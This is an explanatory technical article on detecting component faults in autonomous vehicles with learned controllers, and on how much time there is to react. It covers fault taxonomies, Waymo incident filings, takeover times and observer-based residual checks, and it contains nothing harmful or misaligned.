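# Detecting and reacting to component failures in real time in autonomous vehicles with learned controllers

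## What a learned vehicle controller is and what can go wrong with it

An autonomous vehicle is a car, aircraft, boat or robot that senses its surroundings and steers itself for all or part of a trip. Many of these vehicles use a learned controller, which is a control program with some parts trained on data instead of written as rules by an engineer. The trained part is usually a neural network. The hardware around it can still jam, drift, burn out or fall off. Fault detection means noticing these failures while the vehicle is moving, and fault-tolerant control means keeping the vehicle safe afterwards. Control engineers have studied both since the 1970s, mostly for controllers whose working range they could state in advance. A trained network has no stated working range, which makes some of the older methods harder to apply.

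At least three of Waymo's driverless taxis lost a wheel on US roads in 2025, according to crash reports the company filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The automated system was engaged in all three cars, and none had a driver. In Austin in May, a car travelling at 34 mph lost its front left wheel and its underside hit the road; the passenger reported a minor injury (NHTSA, *Report 30270-11003*, 2025). In Los Angeles in August, a car travelling at 22 mph lost its rear left wheel, which rolled across the opposing lanes and hit a kerb (NHTSA, *Report 30270-11591*, 2025). In an earlier case in San Francisco, a car travelling at 23 mph lost a wheel, which hit a parked car and a parked motorcycle (NHTSA, *Report 30270-9806*, 2025).

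Waymo's accounts do not include why the wheels came off, whether the software detected the loss, how long detection took, whether the software braked or steered, or where the car came to rest. The forms are short, so these omissions are weak evidence that the car did nothing. Some of Waymo's other filings include more detail. NHTSA's *Report 30270-14579* (2026) describes a car that slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights on after a tyre hit debris in Mountain View in April 2026. For the three lost wheels, the public record is not enough to determine whether fault detection worked.

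Who has to react to a failure depends on the level of automation, which the engineering association SAE International numbers from 0 to 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car may steer and keep its distance, but a human must stay fully engaged in driving, as the National Law Review explains. That person is the backup for every fault. NHTSA groups Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems, which take over the driving task. A Level 3 car still relies on a person to take the wheel when alerted. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) notes that at Level 4 and above, designers can no longer include the driver as a fallback in the safety concept. If a wheel comes off a driverless taxi, for example, software has to detect the failure and brake, whereas in a Level 2 car the driver would feel the lurch and brake.

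### The control loop

A vehicle controller works in a loop that runs many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) sense the surroundings, while wheel-speed sensors and gyroscopes (which measure how fast the body is turning) track the vehicle's own motion. Perception software turns these raw signals into a description of the lanes, the other road users and the vehicle's position. Planning software chooses a path and a speed for the next few seconds, and control software converts them into a steering angle and a braking or driving force. Actuators, the motors and valves that move the steering and the brakes, carry out these commands. The sensors then measure how the vehicle responds, and the loop starts again.

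Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, write the loop in a form that shows where things can break:

$$x_{k+1} = f_{\sigma}(x_k, u_k), \qquad y_k = h_{\sigma}(x_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(\mathcal{I}_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the vehicle at time step $k$ (its position, speed and so on), $u_k$ is the command, and $y_k$ is the sensor output. The function $f$ describes how the vehicle moves, and $h$ describes how the sensors measure its state. The controller $\pi$ computes the command from $\mathcal{I}_k$, which is everything measured so far. The current mode, such as "normal" or "burst tyre", is $\sigma$. A burst tyre changes $f$, so the same command produces a different motion. A sensor fault changes $h$, so the measurements are wrong even though the vehicle responds to commands as before. A fault in the computer corrupts $\pi$.

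Almost any part of $\pi$ can be learned. In a modular system, each stage is a separate program. Neural networks are most useful in perception, because nobody has managed to write good rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image. Planning may also be learned, while the last step, from path to steering angle, is often a conventional control law. An end-to-end network replaces most of these stages, taking camera images as input and producing a path or even a steering angle.

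This choice affects how easily a monitor can find a fault. A modular car produces intermediate results that another program can check. If the camera software reports an empty lane and the radar reports a solid object 40 metres ahead, one of them is wrong. An end-to-end network may have no list of objects to check, unless its designers also train it to produce one. Both designs share a weakness because a neural network returns an output for any input of the right size. A network that steers from camera images will still produce a steering angle when a dead camera sends it a black frame.

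### Faults, failures and things that are neither

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a fault as any abnormal state that could make a component, or the system it belongs to, stop doing its job. Control engineers use a slightly wider definition that suits all kinds of vehicles, in which a fault is an unpermitted departure of a component from its normal behaviour. A fault can cause an error, which is a wrong value somewhere in the system, and an error can cause a failure, which is the loss of a function the vehicle needs. For example, a cracked solder joint (fault) can make a speed reading jump to zero (error), which stops the anti-lock brakes from working (failure). Fault-tolerant control aims to prevent faults from leading to failures.

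Usage varies between fields. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, published by the control engineers' federation IFAC, defines a failure as a permanent interruption and a malfunction as an intermittent irregularity. In everyday speech, a malfunction is simply a fault. In the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, a fault results from a failure, rather than the other way round (Electropedia, *fault*, 2015).

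A functional insufficiency is a limitation that makes a system hazardous even though nothing in it is broken. ISO 21448 covers these insufficiencies and excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. ISO (2022) distinguishes insufficiencies of specification, where the designers asked for the wrong behaviour or forgot a case, from insufficiencies of performance, where a component cannot do what they asked. Two Waymo recalls help illustrate the distinction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that may slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. These cars could detect the water and still take the wrong action. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars may drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they give too much priority to avoiding other hazards or because they fail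 to recognise the zone. The wrong priorities seem to be an insufficiency of specification and the missed recognition one of performance, and the filing leaves open the possibility of both.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover what a passenger would experience as one kind of danger. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 21448 justifies the split by the need for different countermeasures, but the split gives developers the extra work of keeping two sets of analyses consistent. The justification makes sense for spare parts. A second, identical camera solves the problem if the first burns out, but not if the camera software cannot see through glare, because both cameras then have the same blind spot. The split also leaves gaps. ISO 26262 addresses malfunctioning electronics, so it does not cover a wheel that comes off, which is a mechanical fault. ISO 21448 does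 not cover the lost wheel either, though it might treat the software designers' failure to plan for one as an insufficiency of specification.

A disturbance is an unknown, uncontrolled input that acts on the vehicle, such as a gust of wind or a bump in the road. Controllers exist largely to cope with disturbances, and a good one compensates for them without triggering an alarm.

Distribution shift is a change that makes the inputs or dynamics a controller meets in use differ from those in its training data. It is defined relative to a particular data set, so it can overlap with everything above. Snow, for example, is a shift for a network that learned to drive in Arizona but not for one that learned in Norway. Faults often cause a shift because training data come mostly from healthy vehicles. Public data sets of difficult driving do little to supply the missing fault data. *Exteroceptive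 Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, found that these data sets concentrate on weather and largely omit hardware, calibration and software faults.

### Kinds of fault

The simplest way to sort faults is by where they occur. Sensor faults include dead camera pixels, a lidar laser that loses power, and a radar amplifier that weakens. Actuator faults include a stuck valve and a steering motor that delivers half its torque. Computer faults range from a crashed program to two sensor clocks that fall out of sync, so that the car combines a fresh radar scan with a stale image. Vehicle body faults affect the tyres, wheels and suspension. Outside events cause many of these faults. NHTSA's *Report 30270-14831* (2026) describes a Waymo car that ran over debris at 19 mph in Los Angeles, which deflated its front left tyre.

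Faults also differ in how they develop over time. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, separates abrupt faults, which appear as a step, from incipient faults, which drift, and intermittent faults, which come and go. The wheel separations were abrupt, at least at the end, though a loosening wheel might have given some warning. Gradual faults can go unnoticed because any feedback controller compensates for them. As a motor slowly weakens, the controller commands slightly more, so the car stays on course while the margin for further correction disappears. An intermittent fault may vanish before anyone can examine it, but *Fault* (2025), from the CCAM Taxonomy glossary of automated-driving terms, notes that it can also be a sign that a component is close to failing permanently.

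The third distinction is mathematical. An additive fault adds an unwanted quantity $b$ to a signal, and a multiplicative fault scales it:

$$y_{\text{measured}} = y_{\text{true}} + b, \qquad u_{\text{actual}} = \gamma\, u_{\text{commanded}}, \quad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

A gyroscope that reads 2 degrees per second while the car stands still has an additive bias. A brake that gives 60% of the requested force has a loss of effectiveness, with $\gamma = 0.6$. The difference matters for detection because a bias is always present, whereas a loss of effectiveness shows only when the controller uses the actuator. If the command $u$ is zero, $\gamma u$ is zero whatever $\gamma$ is, so a car can cruise for an hour with failing brakes and normal signals.

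### Four tasks and the functions that must survive

Handling a fault involves up to four tasks. Detection determines that something is wrong. Isolation finds the component responsible. Estimation, which IFAC calls identification, measures how large the fault is and how it changes. Reaction changes what the vehicle does.

An example steering system from Stolte and colleagues illustrates the tasks. The car has no steering column. Two electric motors, A and B, push the steering rack, and a computer divides the required torque between them, so that $\tau = \tau_A + \tau_B$. Suppose motor A loses 70% of its strength. Detection means noticing that the front wheels lag behind the requested angle. Isolation means identifying motor A as the cause, when a fault in motor B or the angle sensor could also explain the lag. Estimation means determining that the loss is 70%. One possible reaction is to switch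 motor A to a state in which it produces no torque and steer with B alone. If B can supply the full range of torque the car needs, steering is as good as before, and Stolte and colleagues call the system fail-operational. If B can supply less, but enough to drive safely, the system is fail-degraded, and the planner has to avoid sharp turns.

Because the car has a second motor, it can stop using motor A without estimating how weak it is. A car with only one motor needs that estimate, because its controller has to work with whatever strength the motor has left.

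An essential function is one that must survive a fault for the vehicle to reach safety. Stolte and colleagues offer a notation that helps identify these functions. For a combination of faults $f$, they set $o(f) = 1$ if the system is safe and still provides its function, $o(f) = 0$ if it is safe without providing it, and $o(f) = -1$ otherwise. A car's engine can usually fail with $o(f) = 0$, because a car without drive can roll to the roadside. The brakes and steering of a moving car cannot, so they are essential until the car has stopped, ideally in what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Lift and attitude control are essential for a drone in the air, as is balance for a walking robot. Whether a function is essential also depends on the situation, since a car on a railway crossing needs its engine.

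Any claim that a vehicle "tolerates faults" therefore needs to list those faults. With 20 distinct faults there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations, and Stolte and colleagues observe that one uncovered combination invalidates a claim about the whole system. Car makers commonly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, but a single hard impact can both break a sensor and bend a wheel.

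### Hard cases

Mud on a camera lens makes the image useless even though the electronics still work. Possenti and colleagues call such interference a fault in a broad sense but assign it to ISO 21448 because it comes from outside the sensor. In practice, a muddy camera behaves like a broken one. The mud stays in place, a clean camera nearby helps, and the right response is to wash the lens or stop relying on that camera.

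When the sun is low, the software can miss the car ahead even though the camera is clean and intact. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the inability to detect an obstacle under particular lighting as its example of an insufficiency. Washing the camera or adding a spare that faces the same way does not help. Radar helps because poor light hardly affects it, as does slowing down until the road bends away from the sun.

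Black ice changes how the vehicle moves, but under the definitions above it is a change in the environment, because no component has departed from its normal behaviour. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless list lost friction among "dynamics faults". The ice is also a distribution shift if the controller never trained on it. If the car cannot handle ice that its designers should have expected, it also has a functional insufficiency. Mathematically, the ice resembles a loss of effectiveness, because each degree of steering turns the car less. The table below shows why this resemblance is dangerous.

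A stray particle can flip a bit in the computer, which is a fault even though the chip itself is undamaged. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. If a network weight of 0.5 is stored as a standard 32-bit number, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Although the cause is momentary, the wrong weight stays in memory until the computer corrects or reloads it.

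The camera knocked two degrees out of line may be the worst of the five. Its images are sharp and look like ordinary training data, so a monitor that looks for unusual images has little to detect. But every object appears in the wrong direction. At distance $d$ the sideways error is $d \tan 2^\circ$, which is 1.75 metres at 50 metres, half the width of a typical lane. Possenti and colleagues class calibration errors as faults in the strict sense. A slow drift with temperature is harder to classify, because if the designers knew about it and didn't allow for it, the fault is arguably in the specification rather than the camera. Estimating the error is useful in either case, because once the angle has been estimated, the car can rotate the image back and keep driving.

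The hard cases also show why an alarm alone is not enough. Suppose the gyroscope reads a lower turn rate than the steering command should produce. The difference between a sensor's reading and a model's prediction is called a residual, and all the causes below can produce the same residual.

| Cause | What it is | Suitable reaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering motor at half strength | Actuator fault | Command more torque or use the second motor; slow down |
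| Black ice | Change in the environment | Steer less, brake very gently |
| Gyroscope reads too low | Sensor fault | Ignore the gyroscope; the car is turning correctly |
| Crosswind | Disturbance | Correct the steering and carry on |
| Commands reach the motor late | Computer fault | Switch to a backup computer |

These causes call for conflicting reactions. Steering more is right for the weak motor. On ice it can make matters worse, because a tyre's sideways grip peaks at a certain angle and steering beyond that point adds no grip. If the gyroscope is faulty, steering more sends a healthy car off its intended path. Other measurements can separate the causes. A sensor on the steering rack shows whether the front wheels actually turned, and the speed difference between the left and right wheels gives a separate indication of whether the car turned. The car may have very little time to collect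 this evidence. If it has to act before it knows the cause, slowing down gently is compatible with every row of the table, as long as the traffic behind leaves room.

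## How much time there is to detect a fault and react

A car that waits to find the cause of a fault before reacting uses up time, and how much it has depends on the fault, the speed and the space around the car. ISO 26262 expresses the limit as the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds. Two shorter intervals have to fit inside it. The detection interval runs from the fault to the alarm, and the reaction interval runs from the alarm until the car reaches a safe state or a temporary emergency mode. Niedermaier, Heisse and Wagner (2020), in *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems*, adapt this timeline to internet-connected devices and mark four moments on it. The fault occurs at $t_1$, the alarm comes at $t_2$, the reaction ends at $t_3$, and the failure becomes possible at $t_4$. The requirement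 is then

$$\underbrace{(t_2 - t_1)}_{\text{detection}} + \underbrace{(t_3 - t_2)}_{\text{reaction}} \;<\; \underbrace{t_4 - t_1}_{\text{fault-tolerant interval}}$$

The emergency mode matters because a car takes much longer to stop than to leave its lane. Steering therefore has to recover within a fraction of a second and then keep working for several seconds while the car slows. ISO's *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems* (2026) applies to cars that a human steers with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Its safe state after a loss of steering is a speed of 10 km/h or less, with a warning to the driver. A car braking at a moderate 3.5 m/s² needs almost 8 seconds to slow from 108 km/h to 10 km/h, so the standard requires the steering system to keep working until the car reaches that speed.

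The fault-tolerant interval is hard to measure because engineers can record exactly when a fault starts but judge the start of the hazardous event subjectively, according to Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*. One engineer might consider a car in danger when it touches the lane line, and another only when it is about to hit something. Jones and colleagues instead calculate a hazard score from 0 to 100 using distances, relative speeds, visibility and road conditions. They inject a fault, time how long the score takes to cross a threshold, and use the shortest time found for each hazard. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but it stays the same from one test to the next.

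### A steering fault in a straight lane

A car 2.1 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.75 m on each side. Suppose a steering fault gives it a constant sideways acceleration $a$. After time $t$ it has moved $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ sideways, so it touches the line when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}at^2 = 0.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t_{\text{line}} = \sqrt{1.5/a}$$

A correction has to begin earlier, because the car already has a sideways speed of $at$. If the correction produces an equal and opposite acceleration, it takes another $t$ seconds to stop the sideways motion, and the car covers another $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ in that time. The total is $at^2$, which gives

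$$t_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{0.75/a}$$

For $a = 1$ m/s², the car touches the line after 1.22 seconds and the correction must begin within 0.87 seconds. For $a = 3$ m/s², the times are 0.71 and 0.50 seconds. Tripling the acceleration cuts both times by only about 40%, because they are inversely proportional to the square root of the acceleration.

"Equal and opposite" describes the net motion of the car. If the fault is still pushing sideways, the correction must first cancel that push and then supply as much again. A weaker correction has to start sooner. If its net acceleration is $c$ and the space on each side is $d$, the limit becomes

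$$t_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{a\,(1 + a/c)}}$$

If $a = 3$ m/s² and the backup can produce only half that acceleration in the opposite direction, the car has 0.41 seconds, rather than 0.50, to detect the fault and react.

### Losing the steering in a bend

Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, studied a car whose automatic steering stops working in a bend. The road pushes the front wheels back towards straight ahead, and the car leaves the bend in a straight line. Relative to the lane, the car accelerates sideways at $v^2/R$, where $v$ is the speed and $R$ the radius of the bend. At 100 km/h in a bend of 380 m radius, this is 2.0 m/s². With the 0.88 m of space in their example, the straight-lane formula gives 0.93 seconds to reach the line. They calculated 0.85 seconds, mostly because a front corner reaches the line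 before the middle of the car does. They then added 0.14 seconds for the car to start leaving its path, for a total of 0.99 seconds.

A driving simulator connected to real steering hardware gave 1.08 seconds for the same bend. The calculation and the simulator agreed less well at low speed. In a left turn of 15 m radius at 20 km/h, the calculation gave 0.59 seconds and the simulator gave 1.23 seconds. The calculation assumes that the steering returns to centre instantly, but in a tight turn it has to turn back a long way, and the simulated car left its lane before the steering reached centre. A test with a real car in this turn gave a result close to the simulator's.

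Kaihara and colleagues then subtracted half a second for the car to settle once steering returns. This left 490 milliseconds in the 380 m bend and 240 milliseconds in the tightest expressway bend, and they took the 240 milliseconds as their design target. The target is cautious, since the simulator's time for that bend would have left 530 milliseconds. Their backup computer ran the same calculations in step with the main one and took over within 10 milliseconds of detection, with no visible change in the car's path. However, the test forced a mismatch that the main computer was built to catch, so it gives little indication of how long a subtler fault would go unnoticed.

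### Why a human is usually too slow

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* gives what it describes as a well-accepted definition of takeover time, the interval from a request to take over until the person starts driving manually. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* cites an average reaction time of about 2.72 seconds. Professional test drivers are faster. *Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of reports to California's motor vehicle department, found that they reacted to a system-failure alert in an average of 0.83 seconds at Google and 0.84 at Mercedes-Benz. These drivers were watching for trouble, and their times don't include any delay before the alert.

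Automation seems to slow drivers' reactions. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* summarises an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which a sudden crosswind pushed cars out of their lane. Drivers steering manually reacted after 0.69 seconds on average, and those using partial automation after 1.27 seconds.

Turning the lane formula around gives the largest sideways acceleration each group could correct in time, $a = 0.75/t^2$.

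| Driver | Average reaction | Largest correctable acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering manually, crosswind | 0.69 s | 1.6 m/s² |
| Google test driver, after an alert | 0.83 s | 1.1 m/s² |
| Partial automation, crosswind | 1.27 s | 0.47 m/s² |
| Average from takeover research | 2.72 s | 0.10 m/s² |

None of these would be enough for the 380 m bend, where losing the steering produces 2.0 m/s². The table is also optimistic, because it uses averages and many people take longer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that the spread of takeover times grows with their average. It also found that people took over faster in urgent situations and when they could hear or feel the alert, and more slowly when they were using a handheld device.

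Alerts help only if they come early enough. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two production cars in situations beyond the limits of their lane-keeping. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) found longer warning times when it injected faults into openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. The average time between alert and hazard ranged from 2.71 to 6.08 seconds across its scenarios, while a person typically takes 1.8 seconds to react to a visual warning. However, the fault-tolerant interval concerns the shortest gap, which can be much shorter than the average.

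A system that doesn't detect its own failure gives no alert. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* calls this a silent failure, and the driver then needs time to notice the problem as well as respond to it.

### Other failures and vehicles

The same two questions apply to any failure: when does harm become possible, and when must the correction begin? Simple models give rough answers.

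Brakes can fail unnoticed until the car needs them, so it is more useful to measure the time available from when the traffic ahead slows. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 30 m apart. If the front car brakes at 6 m/s² and the rear car has no brakes, they collide after $\sqrt{2 \times 30/6} = 3.2$ seconds. If the rear car has a backup brake that works as well as the front car's brakes, but starts braking $t$ seconds after the front car, it travels $30t$ metres further before stopping. To avoid a collision, it therefore has to start braking within 1.0 second of the front car.

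A burst tyre drags on its side of the car and turns the car towards that side. Stolte (2021), in *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control*, counted 23 publications on control after a blowout among the 172 in his survey. For a rough time limit, suppose a burst front tyre adds 900 N of drag at 0.8 m from the car's centreline. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2023) gives a standard two-wheel model of a 1,845 kg test car. In that model, at 30 m/s, this drag produces a steady sideways acceleration of about 0.46 m/s². The estimate ignores the grip the burst tyre loses, so the real car could leave its lane sooner.

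Drones have less time. When a 0.5 kg drone with four rotors loses one, the opposite rotor keeps pushing up and tips the drone over. If the arms are 17 cm long and the moment of inertia is 0.003 kg m², the drone's rotation accelerates at about 70 rad/s², and it is on its side after $\sqrt{\pi/70} = 0.21$ seconds. The drone may be unable to push back equally hard the other way, because switching off the opposite rotor only removes the tipping force.

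| Failure | Hazard if nothing responds | Correction must start within | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering lost, 380 m bend, 100 km/h | Leaves lane after 0.99–1.08 s | 0.49 s | Kaihara and colleagues: calculation and simulator |
| Steering lost, 88 m bend, 50 km/h | Leaves lane after 0.74–1.03 s | 0.24 s | Kaihara and colleagues: calculation and simulator |
| Brakes lost, 30 m behind a braking car, 108 km/h | Collision after 3.2 s | 1.0 s | Calculation above |
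| Front tyre bursts, straight lane, 108 km/h | Touches line after about 1.8 s | About 1.3 s | Calculation above |
| One of four drone rotors lost | On its side after 0.21 s | Well under 0.21 s | Calculation above |

### The last safe intervention time

The fault-tolerant interval is a worst case that engineers fix during design. On an empty road, a car with failed brakes may have a minute. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, define a limit that the car recalculates as it drives. The last safe intervention time is how long the car can continue with its current plan and still avoid unreasonable risk by switching to an emergency manoeuvre. In simplified form,

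$$\tau_L = \max\{\theta : R^{\theta}(\tau) < R_{\max} \text{ for every future time } \tau\}$$

Here $R^{\theta}(\tau)$ is the predicted risk at time $\tau$ if the car follows its plan until time $\theta$ and then starts the emergency manoeuvre. The risk is the sum, over all bad events, of each event's probability times its severity. If the prediction contains no dangerous event, $\tau_L$ is infinite.

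For a stationary obstacle at distance $D$, and emergency braking at $b$, the definition reduces to

$$\tau_L = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2b}$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 45 m from an obstacle, with brakes that can deliver 8 m/s², has 1.0 second left before it must brake. If the obstacle is 100 m away, it has 3.75 seconds. If the brakes have lost 40% of their effect, the car at 45 m has only 0.17 seconds, but a monitor that hasn't detected the brake fault still calculates 1.0 second. The calculation also depends on the car's perception, because an obstacle that no sensor has detected does not shorten the calculated $\tau_L$.

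Hanselaar and colleagues use this time to avoid reacting to every brief error. Their program compares several independent driving systems in the same car. They suggest treating a plan as sufficiently safe if at least 1.5 seconds remain, and starting the emergency manoeuvre when only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds remain, to allow for the delay of the brakes. Between those limits, the program can give the current system time to correct itself before switching to another, so the car doesn't have to brake hard if one system briefly detects a pedestrian who isn't there.

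### Where the time goes

A monitor has to spend some of the available time on each step between the fault and the first corrective movement. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 asks engineers to divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how. For a monitor that raises an alarm after $n$ bad samples in a row, a simple budget is

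$$T = nT_s + T_{\text{net}} + T_{\text{arb}} + T_{\text{act}}$$

$T_s$ is the time between samples, which Hanselaar and colleagues put at 0.05 to 0.2 seconds for typical sensors. In the worst case, the fault occurs just after a sample, so nearly a whole period passes before the first bad sample. The remaining $n-1$ periods are the persistence window, which stops a single glitch from triggering an alarm but lengthens the delay. $T_{\text{net}}$ is the time a neural network takes to process a sample, $T_{\text{arb}}$ is the time to choose between the main system and its backup, and $T_{\text{act}}$ is the lag before the steering or brakes respond.

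The straight-lane fault at 3 m/s² allows 0.50 seconds for detection and reaction. Collecting three bad samples at 0.1-second intervals takes 0.3 seconds, and the assumed delays of 0.05 seconds for the network, 0.01 for arbitration and 0.1 for the actuator bring the total to 0.46. Requiring a fourth bad sample raises the total to 0.56 seconds, which is too late. Sampling twice as often reduces the three-sample total to 0.31 seconds.

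The budget assumes that the first sample after the fault looks wrong, but whether it does depends on what the sensor measures. At 1 m/s², the car has moved only 5 mm sideways after 0.1 seconds. If a camera can measure the car's position in the lane to within 10 cm, it needs 0.45 seconds to detect the movement, about half of the 0.87 seconds available. An accelerometer can respond to the fault almost at once, but it responds to a gust of wind in the same way.

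The fastest checks belong close to the actuator, where a steering computer can compare its own command with a duplicate calculation without waiting for a camera or a network. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), spreading a function over many computers adds delay, while moving it to one central computer reduces the delay but creates a single point of failure. If a backup system has to take over, the available time must also cover choosing the right one. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires every possible sequence of switching steps to finish within the fault-tolerant interval.

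### Missing data and wrong data

A missing message is the easiest fault to detect on time. If a camera should send an image every 100 milliseconds and each image should take at most 30 milliseconds to arrive, the receiver can raise an alarm 130 milliseconds after the last image it received was due to leave the camera. This limit doesn't depend on what the car is doing or what the missing image would have shown.

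In *Maxwait*, Paladino, Li and Lee (2026) turn this idea into a general rule for computers that exchange time-stamped messages. Before processing an event with time stamp $t$, a computer waits until every input has delivered its messages up to $t$, or until its own clock reaches $t + \text{maxwait}$. It then processes the event with the messages it has. If a message arrives after that, the computer runs a fault handler. The waiting time has to cover the network delay, the processing delay and the error between the two clocks. Paladino and colleagues acknowledge that few practical systems can guarantee an upper bound on these delays, so a slow message may trigger the handler even when nothing has failed.

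Unlike some systems, a moving car cannot wait indefinitely for information. In one example of a system that can, software that opens an aircraft door must first determine whether a ramp is outside, and it can keep the door shut until it does.

A timeout cannot catch a message that arrives on time with the wrong content. Suppose a speed sensor sticks at 20 m/s while the car is cruising at 20 m/s. Every reading is correct, so no monitor can find the fault from the readings alone. If the car then slows at 0.5 m/s² and the monitor tolerates errors of up to 1 m/s, the alarm comes 2 seconds after the car starts slowing, which could be an hour after the sensor stuck. No fixed limit covers every case, because the delay depends on the size of the error, the noise in the other measurements, and whether the car does anything that exposes the fault.

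A second sensor helps detect a fault unless both sensors go wrong together. In an example from ISO (2018), an alarm goes off if two temperature sensors differ by 5 °C or more. If a common cause shifts both readings by similar amounts, the difference stays below 5 °C and the fault goes undetected. Similarly, a simple timeout won't detect a camera program that keeps resending its last image with new time stamps.

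### Faults that build up gradually

The fault-tolerant interval starts when the fault occurs, but a gradual fault, such as a steering motor weakening over months, may have no definite start. Stolte found that few of the publications he surveyed considered faults that change over time. Most model a fixed loss of strength or a stuck actuator.

It helps to count back from the hazard instead of forward from the fault. Let $\gamma$ again be the fraction of its strength that the motor still has, and suppose that the hardest manoeuvre the car might need takes 60% of full strength. The hazard becomes possible when $\gamma$ falls below 0.6, even if the car is driving straight at the time. If a monitor raises the alarm at $\gamma_{\text{alarm}}$ and the motor weakens at a rate $\rho$, the time left is

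$$T_{\text{left}} = \frac{\gamma_{\text{alarm}} - 0.6}{\rho}$$

With an alarm threshold of 0.8, a motor that loses one percentage point per hour takes 20 hours to trigger the alarm, which is enough time to finish the trip and book a repair. An overheating motor that loses ten points per second triggers it in 2 seconds. For the slow fault, estimating $\gamma$ accurately matters much more than estimating it quickly. But if the monitor misses the loss, it first becomes apparent during an emergency swerve, with only tenths of a second to respond.

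Slow sensor drift can be harder to detect than a sudden jump. Suppose the car's estimate of its position in the lane drifts by 1 cm per second. The controller follows the estimate, so the car reaches the lane line after 75 seconds while the estimate still places it in the centre. A monitor that compares the estimate with a second, independent measurement and raises an alarm when they differ by 20 cm would detect the drift after 20 seconds, leaving 55 seconds to react. However, if the monitor resets the difference to zero every 10 seconds to remove harmless offsets, the difference never exceeds 10 cm, which is too small to trigger the alarm.

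Gradual faults also affect how engineers should score a detector. A delay of 20 seconds leaves plenty of time here, whereas a sudden steering fault allows only 0.50 seconds. The time between alert and hazard, which the openpilot experiments measured, is a fairer basis for comparing detectors because it does not depend on deciding when the fault began.

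## Detecting faults with a model of the vehicle

A vehicle can detect a drifting sensor without a duplicate by comparing its reading with a value predicted from other measurements. If a car travels at 20 m/s with its front wheels turned by 1 degree, and its axles are 2.8 m apart, geometry predicts that it turns at about 7.1 degrees per second. A gyroscope reading of 9.1 degrees per second is therefore suspect. Control engineers call this method analytical redundancy, because a mathematical model and the healthy sensors together predict what each sensor should read. The survey *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with hardware redundancy, which means fitting duplicates and is commonly recommended for safety-critical systems.

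The method suits learned controllers because it needs a model of only the vehicle. The monitor takes the neural network's steering command and predicts how the car should respond, regardless of how the network computed the command. Equations can predict the car's motion but not a camera image, so the method mainly covers actuators and motion sensors. Where engineers cannot write down the equations, a neural network can learn to make the prediction instead.

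### From prediction to alarm

An observer is a program that runs a model alongside the vehicle and keeps correcting it with measurements. The Kalman filter is an observer that sets the size of the correction according to how noisy the model and the sensors are. Each time step involves three calculations:

$$\hat{x}_k^- = A\hat{x}_{k-1} + Bu_{k-1}, \qquad r_k = y_k - C\hat{x}_k^-, \qquad \hat{x}_k = \hat{x}_k^- + K r_k$$

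The first predicts the vehicle's state from the previous estimate and the command $u$. The second subtracts the predicted sensor reading, $C\hat{x}_k^-$, from the actual reading $y_k$ to give the residual $r_k$. The third moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement, by an amount that depends on the gain $K$.

For example, a car with an estimated speed of 20.00 m/s is braking at 3 m/s². At 100 samples a second, the model predicts a speed of 19.97 m/s at the next sample. The wheel-speed sensor reads 20.07 m/s, so the residual is 0.10 m/s. With a gain of 0.2, the new estimate is 19.97 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 19.99 m/s. If healthy residuals have a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, this one is two standard deviations from zero, which is not unusual.

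The simplest decision rule raises an alarm when a residual crosses a fixed threshold. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and the threshold is three standard deviations from zero, 0.27% of healthy residuals cross it. At 100 samples a second, that is one false alarm every 3.7 seconds on average. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more small faults.

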